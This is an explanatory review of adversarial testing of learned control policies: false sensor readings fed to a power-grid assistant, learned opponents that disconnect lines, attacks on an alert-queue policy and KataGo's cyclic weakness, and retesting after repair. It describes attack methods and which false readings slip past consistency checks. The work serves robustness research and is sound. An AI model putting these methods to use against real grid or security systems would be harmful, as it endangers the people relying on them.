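| Competition | Substations | What was new |
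|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 14 | Switching only, episodes of one month |
| Spring 2020 | 36 | Planned maintenance, about 65,000 possible actions |
| Summer 2020 | 36 and 118 | Changes to generator output; on the smaller grid, an opponent that disconnects lines |
| 2021 | 36 | An alarm to call the human operator |
| 2022 and 2023 | 118 | Batteries and much more wind and solar power |
| 2026 | 118 | A new edition based on that of 2023, with surprise outages in three regions |

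One of the two winners in 2019 introduced the rule of doing nothing until some line's loading passes a threshold, and every later entry in the survey adopted it. Many entries also simulate their most promising actions before choosing one. Learning has not always been decisive, since the programs that placed second and third in 2022 searched through lists of actions without any learned policy.

Without an opponent, the task is easier than a real operator's. Grid companies normally follow the *N-1* rule, which requires the grid to keep working after losing any single line or power station. Training only on an intact grid does not teach a policy to prepare for such a loss.

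### Three ways to corrupt the assistant's data

Tjhay and colleagues corrupted the assistant's data rather than attacking the lines. They built three programs to produce the false readings. They tested a ready-made policy from the Grid2Op collection on the 14-substation grid, using 35 episodes of up to 8,064 steps.

The *random agent* imitates faulty equipment. At each step it starts a new fault with probability p, which the researchers varied from 20% to 100%. A fifth of the faults set one reading to zero, and the rest multiply one reading by a random factor. Faults last six steps on average, so about 6p are active at once. When p is 100%, roughly six readings are wrong at any time, on a grid with 20 lines, 11 loads and 6 generators.

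The *gradient-based agent* changes every reading by up to 10% at every step, making repeated small moves that lower the policy's score for its preferred action. It doesn't search for a harmful alternative, so the policy may switch to whichever action has the next-highest score.

The *learned agent* uses reinforcement learning to decide when and how to interfere. Its reward is the damage to the assistant's performance. It can do nothing, push the policy towards a particular action with changes of up to 10%, or replace up to three readings with zero or a very large number. Trying every combination of readings would take too long, so a preliminary search selects the most promising ones.

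### Reward, survival and changed recommendations

The researchers compared each perturbed run with a run on correct data. Their three main measures were total reward, the number of steps before a grid failure, and reward per action. Reward per action falls if the assistant needs more actions to achieve the same result, which would mean more work for a dispatcher.

Reward and survival time stayed above 90% of their normal values under the gradient-based agent and under the random agent at every setting except the highest. Under the learned agent, all three main measures fell below 30%.

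Reward per action moved in opposite directions under the two milder agents. It dropped considerably under random faults, so the assistant intervened more often to keep the grid running. Under the gradient-based agent it rose above 120%. If the total reward stayed about the same, the assistant was acting roughly a sixth less often. Tjhay and colleagues take this as a sign of resilience, but the assistant may also have missed some useful interventions whose absence did little harm in these episodes.

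They also counted how often the false data changed the action, and scored how similar the new action was to the original. A score of 1 means the two actions are identical, and 0 means they share no changes and affect none of the same substations.

| | Random, p = 20% | Random, p = 100% | Gradient-based | Learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed actions per 1,000 steps | 6.1 | 33.7 | 1.7 | 53.4 |
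| Similarity of the new action | 0.005 | 0.004 | 0.240 | 0.025 |

The gradient-based agent changed only about 13 actions in a four-week episode, and the replacements were comparatively similar to the originals. The assistant's good result therefore shows that its recommendations were hard to change in this way, but provides little evidence of how well the grid would cope with a bad recommendation.

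Chen, Arnold and colleagues had much more success with the same basic method in an earlier study, *Understanding the Safety Requirements for Learning-based Power Systems Operations* (2021). They cut another learned policy's average reward in a competition environment by 79%, from 202 to 42. They noticed that the policy gave its best actions very similar scores, so a small change in the data was enough to alter their order. But the policy was also poor to begin with, keeping the grid running for an average of only 18 steps with correct data and 5 under attack, so the large percentage drop is weak evidence about an assistant that anyone would consider using.

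Tjhay and colleagues report reward and survival only as percentages, so readers can't tell whether the assistant under attack was still better than no assistant. If the assistant normally completed all 8,064 steps, a survival time below 30% would mean fewer than about 2,400 steps. Even a policy that does nothing often keeps a 14-substation grid running for some time, which is why *Power Grid Control with Graph-Based Distributed Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses it as a baseline.

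### Better search or larger errors?

Tjhay and colleagues conclude that learned perturbation agents reveal weaknesses that random and gradient-based ones miss. Their results show that this assistant can fail badly when its data are wrong, but they don't establish that learning explains the learned agent's advantage, because that agent also had more powerful tools.

The 10% limit applies only when this agent nudges the readings towards a chosen action. When it replaces readings, the error can be any size, and it can corrupt three readings at once. The random agent can also set a reading to zero, but it picks the reading and the moment at random, and it cannot deliberately insert a very large number. The gradient-based agent never exceeds the 10% limit.

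The learned agent's gradient option is otherwise weaker than the gradient-based agent's attack. To save time, it calculates one step with the fast gradient sign method, while the gradient-based agent calculates several. The learned agent's greater damage must therefore come from better timing, from aiming at a harmful action, or from the replaced readings. The paper doesn't report how often the learned agent chose each option, so the contribution of each factor is unknown.

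The learned agent changed about 1.6 times as many actions as the random agent did at its highest setting but did far more damage, so it probably acted at more harmful moments or caused more harmful actions. This could still result from the size of the errors, since an extremely high reading on one line may provoke a more drastic response than a moderately wrong one.

Two further experiments would settle the matter. The first would require the learned agent to stay within 10%. If it still brought survival below 30%, skilful timing and targeting would be enough to explain the result. The second would have a random agent use the same replacements as often as the learned agent, but at random times. If the random agent did as much damage, the assistant's main problem would be that it can't handle extreme readings, which is easier to fix.

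### Recovery figures and early blackouts

In this study, *robustness* means that performance holds up under false data, and *resilience* means that it recovers after a drop. To measure resilience, Tjhay and colleagues compared the reward at each step with the reward in the unperturbed run. They timed each decline to its lowest point and the climb from there to the highest point that followed. In one example, the reward declined for about 190 steps and took another 110 to recover.

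| | Random, p = 20% | Random, p = 100% | Gradient-based | Learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of decline (steps) | 479 | 431 | 476 | 424 |
| Length of recovery (steps) | 527 | 405 | 467 | 518 |
| Lowest reward relative to normal | −8.5 | −8.2 | −8.5 | −6.5 |
| Declines per 1,000 steps | 0.64 | 0.84 | 0.62 | 0.38 |

The assistant's declines were shortest, shallowest and least frequent under the learned agent. By these three of the four measures, the assistant looks most resilient against that agent, even though it caused by far the most blackouts.

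The likely reason is that the figures leave out what happens after a blackout. A decline that ends in a blackout has no recovery to measure, and a collapsed grid can't have another decline. Episodes lasted at most 2,400 steps, so at 0.38 declines per 1,000 steps, the average episode under the learned agent contained less than one recorded decline. The table therefore mainly covers disturbances that the grid survived.

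Reporting the rate per 1,000 steps corrects for the shorter episodes but not for this selection. The share of declines that end in recovery would be more informative, as would giving zero reward to every step after a blackout until the planned end of the episode.

Another measure, the total area between the normal and perturbed reward curves, does not grow steadily as faults become more frequent. As p rises from 20% to 100%, the area goes from 47 to 146, 55, 111 and then 78 per 1,000 steps. The number of changed actions does rise steadily over the same range, so the faults were having more effect. Thirty-five episodes may be too few to measure the area reliably.

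The researchers also tracked how closely the grid's state resembled its state in the unperturbed run. This measure agrees better with the survival figures. Under the learned agent, the grid took 1,057 steps, or more than three and a half days, to return to its closest match, compared with 288 to 452 steps under the others. A different state isn't necessarily worse, though, because a grid can operate safely in many configurations.

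### How plausible are the false readings?

One of a control room's own defences against bad data is a *state estimator*, a program that compares the readings with one another and calculates the state of the grid that fits them best. If 100 megawatts flow into a substation on one line and 50 flow out on each of two others, a reading of zero for the first line leaves 100 megawatts unexplained, and a very large false reading would leave an even bigger discrepancy.

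The learned agent's most extreme options would therefore be the easiest to catch. Tjhay and colleagues intended both of their deliberate attackers to go unnoticed by human experts, but a reading far outside the possible range is unlikely to do so. *Impact Analysis of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Wide-Area Microgrid Control* (2025) found the same trade-off in a small independent grid. Subtle manipulation could degrade control without alerting conventional monitoring, while large false sensor values did great damage but were easier for operators to detect.

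False readings can look abnormal even within the 10% limit. In the example, raising the incoming flow by 10% and lowering both outgoing flows by 10% leaves a gap of 20 megawatts, so the readings contradict each other. The gradient-based agent adjusts readings without requiring them to balance, so a good consistency check might flag some of its false data.

These checks protect the assistant only if they come after the point where the data are corrupted. In the experiments, the false values appear directly in the assistant's input. A fault in the connection between the state estimator and the assistant would have the same effect, although the dispatcher's screen might still be correct.

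Tjhay and colleagues defend their focus on observations by arguing that other parts of the system are harder to attack. Grid companies can keep the policy and its reward function in secure computer systems and restore them quickly, and switching equipment has its own strict security standards. Missing and incorrect measurements, however, are common in real grids even without an attacker.

Chen and colleagues point out that intruders can compromise sensor and communication networks, but add that an adversarial reading can also represent the worst possible measurement noise or estimation error. A test would then be useful even if nobody attacked the grid.

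That is a good reason to test, but the worst possible noise may be extremely unlikely. In the paper's experiment, the calculated attack reduced the policy's reward from 202 to 42, while random noise of the same overall size reduced it to 169. The results varied so much between runs that the drop from random noise may be due to chance.

Tests of voltage control suggest that the vulnerability to false readings lies partly in the learned policies. On a 39-bus grid (a *bus* is a connection point), false readings lowered one learned policy's score from −2.9 to −15.4 and another's from −1.4 to −8.2. The score of a conventional controller, which calculates its actions from a simplified model of the grid, fell only from −1.4 to −2.4.

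A fairer test of an assistant would include the data checks it will have in use. Testers could run all false readings through those checks and measure the damage from the ones that get through. The random agent's missing readings should stay in the test even if the checks detect them, because the checks still have to fill in a value.

### Line outages in the 2020 competition

In an outage test, the line really is out of service, so the test doesn't depend on whether anyone would believe false data. In *Adversarial Training for a Continuous Robustness Control Problem in Power Systems*, Omnes, Marot and Donnot (2020) designed the opponent for the first competition that included outages. Once a day, at a random time, it disconnected one of ten lines for four hours. It favoured lines carrying more than their usual load, but not so strongly that participants could predict its choice.

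The researchers then compared agents from this competition with one from the previous competition, which had no opponent. They ran all of them in both environments. A score of 0 corresponds to doing nothing, and 80 to completing the scenario without reducing operating costs.

| Agent | Built for the competition with outages | Score without outages | Score with outages |
|---|---|---|---|
| rl_agnet | yes | 71.2 | 61.1 |
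| binbinchen | yes | 64.0 | 52.4 |
| lujixiang | yes | 73.7 | 45.0 |
| zenghsh3 | no | 58.2 | 19.1 |
| Reconnects lines only | simple baseline | 25.8 | 10.8 |

The agent from the earlier competition lost two thirds of its score, while the others lost between 14% and 39%. This fits the idea that training with outages helps, but Omnes and colleagues caution that they had only one strong agent without such training. That agent's design also differed in other ways, and the later competition allowed changes in generator output, which gave its participants another way to relieve an overloaded line.

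In a second evaluation, the researchers tested whether the agents prepared for outages in advance. At every step of 24 week-long scenarios, they simulated the loss of each of the ten lines and checked whether any other line would overload immediately. The worst fifth of the outages carried 95% of the weight in the score. With ten lines, a single dangerous outage therefore lowers the score by about 78% of the maximum, and two lower it by 95%.

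The agent rl_agnet scored highest for almost the whole week. For each of the ten lines, it was less likely to leave the grid open to an overload than the baseline that only reconnects lines. The other two agents from the competition with outages did no better than this baseline, even though their competition scores with outages were more than four times as high. They probably relied on responding well after a line was lost, which the evaluation didn't measure. In a decision-support system, such a corrective strategy works only if the dispatcher can approve and carry out the response in time.

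### Learned attacks on winning agents

The competition's opponent followed a fixed procedure. In *Improving Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Power System Control with Adversarial Training*, Pan, Lee and colleagues (2021) replaced it with an opponent that learned which lines to disconnect. They rewarded it for reducing the grid agent's reward and allowed it one attack every 50 steps, or about every four hours. It could choose from about a sixth of the lines, after the researchers had excluded those whose loss caused an immediate blackout.

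Without attacks, the winner of the spring 2020 competition survived an average of 738 of 864 steps on the 36-substation grid. Random line disconnections reduced the average to 55 steps, and the learned opponent reduced it to 35. Most of this agent's decline came from losing lines at all, and the opponent's choice of which lines to disconnect added little.

The winner of the summer 2020 competition completed all 864 steps without attacks and lasted 104 steps under random attacks, but only 7 under the learned opponent. The competition had one outage a day, so winning it did not guarantee that the agent could handle outages about six times as frequent.

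Pan and colleagues also checked whether an attack learned against one agent worked on others. An opponent trained against the spring winner cut that agent's survival from 790 steps to 18, the third-placed agent's from 451 to 98, and a basic agent's from 128 to 27. An opponent trained against the basic agent was much less effective, leaving the spring winner with 444 steps. To defeat a strong agent, an opponent apparently has to find lines that are important to the grid itself, whereas almost any attack defeats a weak one. If so, keeping an agent's design secret would offer limited protection.

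These tests also changed which agent looked better. Against the opponent trained on the basic agent, the spring winner lost 44% of its survival time and the third-placed agent only 9%. Pan and colleagues suggest that the third-placed agent may be robust because it consists of two agents and uses whichever action has the higher predicted reward.

### How far adversarial training helped

Pan and colleagues then tried to make the spring winner more resistant to attack. They trained it normally for 100 rounds, then for another 100 under attack from one of three opponents, which stayed fixed throughout. The table gives the average number of steps survived, out of 864, with the lowest result of three evaluations for each trained agent.

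| Opponent in training | No attacks | Random attacks | Attacks on heavily loaded lines | Learned opponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 738 | 65 | 44 | 46 |
| Random | 746 | 102 | 141 | 24 |
| Heavily loaded lines | 776 | 91 | 108 | 39 |
| Learned | 864 | 308 | 419 | 333 |

Training against the learned opponent improved the agent's results in every column. Survival under that opponent rose sevenfold, and the agent also handled random attacks better, though it had not trained on them. Extra training time alone probably doesn't explain the gains, since agents that trained for just as long against simpler opponents improved far less.

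The repaired agent completed all ten test scenarios without a blackout and at lower cost. This improvement in normal operation is surprising because gains in robustness often reduce average performance. Pan and colleagues attribute it to practice in difficult situations, which also occur, though less often, without an opponent.

The repaired agent was still far from safe under attack. It survived an average of 333 steps, or about 28 hours of a three-day scenario, before a blackout, and its score of −39 was well below the 0 that an agent gets for doing nothing on a grid without attacks. It had also trained against the same kind of learned opponent as the one in the final column. The researchers left repeated rounds of training, in which the opponent learns again after each repair, for later work.

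Training against weaker opponents did not protect the agent from the learned one. An agent trained against random attacks survived 24 steps under the learned opponent, compared with 46 for the agent without attack training. *A cascading policy learning framework for enhancing power grid resilience* raises a similar concern about systems that learn to detect false data, because their effectiveness depends on the attacks used in training.

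### Results on larger grids

Newer studies confirm that outages remain difficult. In *Centrally Coordinated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Control* (2025), a standard learned agent performed about as well as rule-based agents on the 14-substation grid without an opponent, but its performance dropped sharply, to below theirs, when an opponent was added.

In *Risk Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control*, Dogoulis and Cordy (2026) tested policies on three grids. Their own method predicts the risk of each switching action and restricts the policy to the safest ones. Each episode lasted 2,017 steps, or one week.

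| Average steps survived | 14 substations | 36 substations | 118 substations, with opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard learned policy | 1,679 | 1,391 | 113 |
| Policy with risk predictions | 2,017 | 1,774 | 435 |
| Switching part of an agent based on the 2023 winner | not tested | not tested | 718 |

On the largest grid, the opponent could disconnect up to three lines at once, one in each area. On average, none of the policies lasted half the week. This result can't be attributed to the opponent alone, because this grid also had more renewable power and over 73,000 actions to choose from. The averages are rough because each grid had only five test episodes.

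The policies in that comparison could only switch equipment. The hand-designed controller of Krame Kadurha and colleagues could also adjust generators and batteries, and it did much better on a 118-substation grid with outages. In the team's own tests, it completed 706 of 764 week-long episodes, but only 631 without one of its two programs for adjusting generation and storage. Learned components the team tried in earlier versions brought no detectable improvement.

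These tests also show how much the controller gained from its trick of keeping one line switched off in each region, which blocks the simulator's attacks there. With the trick, it faced a total of 62 attacks across 764 episodes. Without it, the controller faced 2,378, or about three per episode, but still completed 679 episodes, so most of its success did not depend on the trick. The trick sometimes hurt, since the controller completed 33 episodes only without it, compared with 60 only with it.

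The same simulator rule distorted the results of a simpler policy that only reconnected lines. Each reconnection made a region open to attack again, although restoring a line on a real grid after a storm does not cause another storm. The reconnecting policy therefore faced almost three times as many attacks as a policy that did nothing, and it completed 92 episodes compared with 152.

Krame Kadurha and colleagues want future tests to use opponents that choose their own timing and targets. If one line in a region were already out of service, such an opponent could attack another line there instead of skipping the region, taking advantage of the fact that the controller had switched off spare capacity.

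## Tests against learned opponents, before and after repair

Pan and colleagues repaired a grid policy once but did not train a new opponent against the repaired version. Researchers studying a security-alert queue and the game of Go did train new opponents after repair, with very different results.

### Training an opponent against a frozen policy

The tester first freezes the policy, so that its weights no longer change. The opponent and the policy then act in the same simulated world. If s is the state, a the opponent's action and b the policy's action, the simulator draws the next state from P(s′ | s, a, b). The frozen policy chooses b with fixed probabilities π(b | s), so the opponent faces a world that follows

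P_opp(s′ | s, a) = Σ_b π(b | s) · P(s′ | s, a, b)

The tested policy is part of the opponent's environment, so the tester can train the opponent with an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm. The tester rewards the opponent when the policy fails, often by giving it the negative of the policy's reward.

An opponent that does the most possible damage to a policy is called a *best response*. Training only approximates one, so the damage a trained opponent does is a lower limit on the worst possible damage. If a trained opponent does little damage, the policy may be robust, or the opponent may be poorly trained.

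Unlike an observation perturbation, a learned opponent makes only legal moves and leaves the policy's data accurate, so checks for false data don't protect against it. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) contrasts its method with an attack that added two stones to a Go program's board. The program's input then falsely implied that it had just chosen a poor move. An attacker with that much control could simply make the program resign. The paper's opponents can only place stones or pass, like any other player.

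An opponent that loses every game learns little from its reward. Wang and colleagues therefore trained theirs against early, weak versions of the program first, then against stronger ones as the opponent improved.

### An attack on a queue of security alerts

Large organisations employ analysts to inspect alerts from their network-monitoring software. Most alerts are false, but a real attack may go unnoticed if too many pile up. In *Two Can Play That Game*, Shah, Sinha and colleagues (2018) worked with the US Army Research Lab to test a learned policy that US defence agencies were considering for managing the alert queue.

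About 1,919 alerts arrive per hour and the regular analysts can inspect 1,920, so nearly every extra alert needs an additional inspection beyond their capacity. The policy can use up to 28,800 additional inspections over two weeks and sets the number each hour. An average wait of more than four hours is unacceptable. The policy's training included random surges of alerts but never an attacker who reacted to its decisions.

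The researchers trained an opponent that chose how many extra alerts to send each hour. Its inputs included the size of the backlog and the number of extra inspections the policy had left, which a real attacker would have to guess. Even with this information, an opponent with a budget of 28,800 alerts never pushed the average wait above three hours in 500 simulated runs. With a 10% larger budget, the wait exceeded four hours in 22% of simulated hours.

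To explain this, Shah and colleagues treated the contest as a *zero-sum game*, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. They proved that some policy guarantees the defender a certain result whatever the attacker does, but how good that result is depends on the two budgets. If the attacker's budget is no larger than the defender's and the analysts work at a constant rate, the defender can limit the backlog well by calling in just enough inspections to bring it back to a threshold whenever it rises above it. If the attacker has over 4,800 more alerts than the defender has inspections, no policy can reliably keep the wait much below four hours. Neither result covers the 10% advantage, which was 2,880 alerts, but some of the damage may reflect a shortage of analysts that no retraining could fix.

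A second attack exploited an assumption in the simulator. An analyst who comes in must stay at least 15 minutes, so the defender adds inspections in blocks of 60. The simulator also made the attacker send alerts in blocks of 60, although a real attacker wouldn't have to. When Shah and colleagues allowed blocks of 30, the opponent learned to provoke more inspections than its alerts required. If every 30 alerts drew 60 inspections, for example, 14,400 alerts would exhaust the defender's budget. The opponent then used its remaining alerts to push the wait above four hours in 12% of hours.

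### Repair and retest

To repair the policy, the team borrowed the *double oracle* method from game theory. They added episodes with the successful attacker to the policy's training, then trained another attacker against the retrained policy. The cycle can continue until a new attacker finds nothing harmful.

Rock-paper-scissors shows why a repaired policy needs to be tested against a newly trained opponent. Suppose a policy plays rock 40% of the time and the other two moves 30% each. An opponent that learns to play paper every time will win more often than it loses. If engineers retrain the policy against this opponent alone, the policy will learn to play scissors every time. This makes it far easier to exploit, because a new opponent can learn to play rock and win every game. A test against the old opponent would not reveal the problem, because the retrained policy would win every game.

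The retrained alert policy passed its retest. It reacted more slowly to small surges, and under the attack that had defeated it before, the wait stayed below two hours in 95% of hours. A newly trained attacker found no harmful strategy. The team also tried smaller blocks, down to single alerts, and found none there either.

This is good evidence that the repair works, but it covers only attackers who send extra alerts, and it depends on how well the same training method could find their best strategies. The task was also small, since the attacker picks only one number per hour, and a simple, fairly safe rule had already been shown mathematically to exist.

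### A superhuman policy with a simple weakness

Go is a much harder case. Two players take turns placing stones on a board, and they capture groups of each other's stones by surrounding them completely. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, learned by playing against itself. It combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations, and it plays better when it examines more positions per move. At 4,096 positions per move, it is much stronger than the best humans.

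Wang and colleagues first trained an opponent against KataGo without search. The opponent won 99.9% of games by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the opponent was ahead on points. Training the opponent took 20.4 GPU-days (days of work by one graphics processor), or 0.13% of what it took to train KataGo.

The researchers then added a rule that prevented such passes, and this opponent lost all 1,000 games against the protected version. A new opponent, trained against that version, found a different weakness. It won all 1,048 games when KataGo played without search and 95.7% when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move. Even when it examined ten million positions per move, which can take more than an hour on good consumer hardware, KataGo without the passing rule lost 72% of 50 games. Training this opponent took 2,223 GPU-days, about 14% of the compute used to train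 KataGo.

In this *cyclic attack*, the opponent gets KataGo to form a ring of stones around a small group of the opponent's stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo could save the ring by capturing the group inside first, but it doesn't detect the threat. It typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. The opponent loses to amateurs, so KataGo's results against strong players did not reveal the problem.

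People could copy the attack. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the trained opponent's games and then, without computer assistance, won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. He also won after giving the program nine free stones at the start, a handicap that would normally make winning hopeless. Other players have since beaten several other leading programs the same way. The trained opponent itself won only 6.1% and 3.5% of games against two programs it had not trained against. Win rates like these can understate the danger, because a person who understands the attack can adapt it.

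### Three attempts to repair KataGo

In December 2022, KataGo's developers changed its training so that 0.08% of its practice games started from cyclic positions. By May 2023, the original opponent won none of 50 games against a version that examined only 32 positions per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the opponent for another 1,155 GPU-days against repaired versions. It won 47% of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, still using a cyclic attack.

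Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, continued these tests with later versions of KataGo and tried two other repairs. One was a nine-round arms race, in which they alternately trained the policy against the latest opponent and the opponent against the latest policy. The other was a new program that used a vision transformer instead of KataGo's usual type of neural network, in case that type was the cause of the weakness.

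| Repaired policy | New opponent | Opponent's win rate (positions the policy examines per move) | Opponent's training cost relative to the policy's |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Non-cyclic "gift" attack | 91% (512) | 6% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | 65% (4,096), 27% (65,536) | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic, larger ring | 75% (4,096), 56% (65,536) | 9% |
| After nine-round arms race | Final opponent of the arms race | 59% (4,096), 42% (65,536) | 26% |
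| After nine-round arms race | Cyclic, from an early non-cyclic opponent | 81% (512), 4% (4,096) | 5% |
| After nine-round arms race | Cyclic, from the original opponent | 91% (512), 5% (4,096) | 9% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 78% (65,536) | 467% |

The last figure is high because the transformer itself had little training, and because each figure includes the training of the earlier opponent from which the new one started.

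All three repairs failed against newly trained opponents, nearly always through another cyclic attack. The attacks differ mainly in the size of the ring and the shape of the group inside it. A person who can defend against one can almost certainly defend against them all. The networks seem to have learned to handle particular shapes without learning the general principle.

The arms race also shows how easily a retest can give false reassurance. Its final opponent beat the repaired policy in 59% of games, but a tester who had trained only the two opponents with win rates of 4% and 5% would have concluded that the policy was nearly safe at 4,096 positions. The final opponent also beat the versions from three earlier rounds, in which the new opponent had done poorly and the defence might have looked successful. A retest should therefore use several opponents with different starting points, and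 a failure to find an attack is stronger evidence of safety if the training was long. The original cyclic opponent made little progress for a few hundred GPU-days before it suddenly found a strategy that worked against deep search.

The computing required is an obvious obstacle. Over the nine rounds, Tseng and colleagues used 282 GPU-days to train the policy and 5,114 to train opponents, so about 95% of the computing went into finding new weaknesses rather than fixing known ones. A developer who skips the retest avoids most of that computing but cannot tell whether the repair works more generally.

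### How far the gains last

The repairs did help. KataGo's official training made attacks require more compute for each percentage point of win rate, and some of the new attacks work poorly when the policy searches deeply. Some attacks also became harder to copy. Pelrine managed the gift attack only when KataGo barely searched, and needed more than 20 attempts to copy one cyclic attack when KataGo searched 512 positions. But another variant worked on the third attempt, with KataGo searching 4,096 positions.

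Changing the network's architecture may partly help. *ResTNet* (2024) reports that a hybrid of a transformer and a more conventional network greatly reduced the known cyclic opponent's success rate, which had averaged 70.44%. Tseng and colleagues note that the hybrid remains vulnerable to some cyclic positions. Success against a known opponent is also weak evidence that the network would withstand a new one.

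Training against more varied attackers can improve a policy even against a familiar one. In *Automated Cyber Defense with Generalizable Graph-based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025), a policy trained against two attackers in a simulated computer network did slightly better against one of them than a policy trained against that attacker alone. Both attackers followed fixed scripts, however, so the result doesn't show how the policy would fare against an attacker that learns.

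Repair can also worsen performance when there is no attack. Peng, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, retrained policies for a battle in the video game StarCraft II against fixed attackers. The win rate rose from 0% to 80% under attack but fell from 95% to 35% without one. The grid policy of Pan and colleagues had improved in both conditions, so repair does not always cause this loss, but a retest has to include episodes without an attack.

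Peng and colleagues also tested PATROL, an existing defence based on game theory. With PATROL, the policy won 82% of battles under attack, but only 38% after they changed the number of attackers and retrained them. They made both changes at once, so the drop doesn't show how much retraining alone would have lowered the win rate.

AI agents that repair software face the same problem. In *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026), a defending agent changed a program's source code in 117 rounds, and the attacking agent won 115 of them. In one round the change stopped the original attack, but the attacker read the new code and found another way in. The rounds came from continuing sessions, so they are not independent trials. Patching code also differs from retraining a policy, but the attacker has a similar advantage because it can study the repair before choosing its next move.

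### Opponents that stay out of the task

The attackers in Peng and colleagues' study are bystanders that don't fight on either side. In the driving tests, they are other cars on the road. They influence the tested policy only through their actions in the shared environment.

The bystanders have no access to the policy's reward and see only part of the world, so the researchers reward them for harming the policy's units or delaying those units' task. A second neural network estimates this reward at each step from what the bystanders can see. The researchers train this network so that its estimates over an episode add up to a score for the final outcome, which the bystanders do learn. The attack algorithm can then identify which moves contributed to a failure many steps later.

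In a StarCraft II battle between two teams of eight, the bystanders cut the tested team's win rate from 95% to 8%. In driving simulations, the success rate fell from 100% to 12% for three cars on a highway and from 72% to 28% for a single car at an intersection. Some of the decline may come from crowding, since three additional cars make an intersection harder to cross even without malicious steering. A comparison with bystanders that move at random would separate the effect of crowding from that of malicious behavior.

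### When a hostile opponent is a realistic assumption

Network defence is the clearest case. *SoK* (2026), a review of reinforcement learning in cybersecurity, notes that real attackers adapt to avoid detection, while the standard training model assumes that the environment's behaviour stays fixed. Yet developers often test defence policies only against scripted attackers. *General Autonomous Cybersecurity Defense* (2025) tested only against the two attackers that came with its simulator because designing new ones is difficult.

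Language models have made this easier. *Trident* (Masukawa, Bryant and colleagues, 2026) trained a small language model to plan attacks on frozen network-defence policies in two simulators. The planner reads a summary of earlier attempts and proposes a complete strategy, which a second model turns into a program. It learns from how well each strategy does compared with others for the same situation. The planner learned to avoid decoy computers, although it can't look up hidden information such as which computers are decoys.

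In one simulator, four leading defence policies scored 628% worse on average against a learned attacker than against the usual scripted one. Scores in that simulator consist of penalties, so this means the penalties became about seven times as large. An average of percentages can exaggerate the damage if one policy had very small penalties to begin with. In the other simulator, the defence policy lost over 99% of its reward. Both results are for policies before repair, and Masukawa and colleagues leave training against the new attacker to future work.

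New tools also give attackers actions that the policy has never faced. *Adaptive Cyber-Defense for Evolving Attacker Capabilities using Reinforcement Learning and Behavior Trees* (2026) trains attackers to use newly added actions and then adapts the defence. In the alert queue, allowing smaller blocks of alerts was enough to create a successful attack.

For other advisory systems, the risk depends largely on whether an attacker can practise. Wang and colleagues' opponent could query KataGo's network without limit, which is realistic for software that anyone can download or buy. A saboteur can't cause thousands of power cuts to learn how a grid company's private assistant reacts, but could train an attack against a similar policy in a public simulator such as Grid2Op and then try it on the real grid, much as Go players carried the cyclic attack from one program to another. Frequent updates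 to the assistant would make such an attack less reliable, although KataGo's successive versions shared the same basic weakness.

In air traffic or shipping, most other parties want to avoid a collision as much as the user does, so testers should restrict a learned opponent to plausible behaviour, as Sitorus and colleagues did with their ships.

An attack on an advisory system succeeds only if the person who receives the advice fails to stop it. Tseng and colleagues call a system *human-robust* if it never fails where a person of ordinary skill, asked to take over at the right moment, would consistently do much better. KataGo does not meet this standard, since even an amateur could make the moves that defeat the cyclic attack. Their definition, however, assumes that an all-knowing observer chooses when the person takes over. A dispatcher must decide this without such help and may see only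 a recommendation with 99% confidence beside it. Testers could account for this by freezing a model of the dispatcher together with the policy and rewarding the opponent only for attacks that the modeled dispatcher fails to stop.

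## Comparisons of simulated failures with real operation

The attack on KataGo also worked in ordinary games because the rules of Go are the same in training and in play. Roads, airspace and power grids always differ from their simulators, so a simulated failure may never occur in reality, and a policy that passes in simulation may still fail in operation. Engineers can measure both errors most directly with cars, because they can repeat a simulated case with a real car on a closed track.

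### Simulated cases on a test track

For *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) built a simulated copy of a test facility in California. They tested a car running Apollo, an open-source driving system, first in the simulator and then on the real track. In each test, the car turns right at an intersection while a pedestrian starts to cross, hesitates and walks on. Cases differ only in how long the pedestrian waits before starting, how far they walk before hesitating, and how long they hesitate. A run counts as unsafe if the centres of the car and the pedestrian come within 2.5 metres of each other.

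About 2% of the 1,294 simulated cases were unsafe. The team ran seven cases on the track, two to five times each, with a motorised platform moving a pedestrian dummy.

| Result in simulation | Cases | Track runs | Unsafe track runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Passed, but similar cases failed | 3 | 10 | 1 |
| Passed, and similar cases passed too | 2 | 5 | 0 |

Cases that failed in simulation also failed in 62.5% of their track runs, including one collision, and cases that passed in simulation also passed in 93.3% of theirs. With so few runs, the 95% confidence intervals are wide, about 24% to 91% for the failure rate and 68% to almost 100% for the pass rate. The real uncertainty is larger because runs of the same case are not independent.

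Even if 93.3% of simulated passes are safe on the track, the unsafe ones can outnumber the confirmed failures, because nearly all simulated cases pass. If the track rates applied to all 1,294 cases, about 16 of the 26 or so simulated failures would be unsafe on the track, as would about 85 of the passes. The estimate of 85 is probably too high, because the team chose most of the passing cases it tested from the edge of the failure region. But the five safe runs in the last row are too few to rule out a failure rate as high as 45% for cases of that kind.

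Only one case passed in simulation but failed on the track. The car stayed 5.85 metres from the pedestrian in simulation, the second-largest distance among the five passing cases, but came within 1.94 metres on the track. The simulated distance gave no warning of this failure, but the simulated failures of cases with similar settings did.

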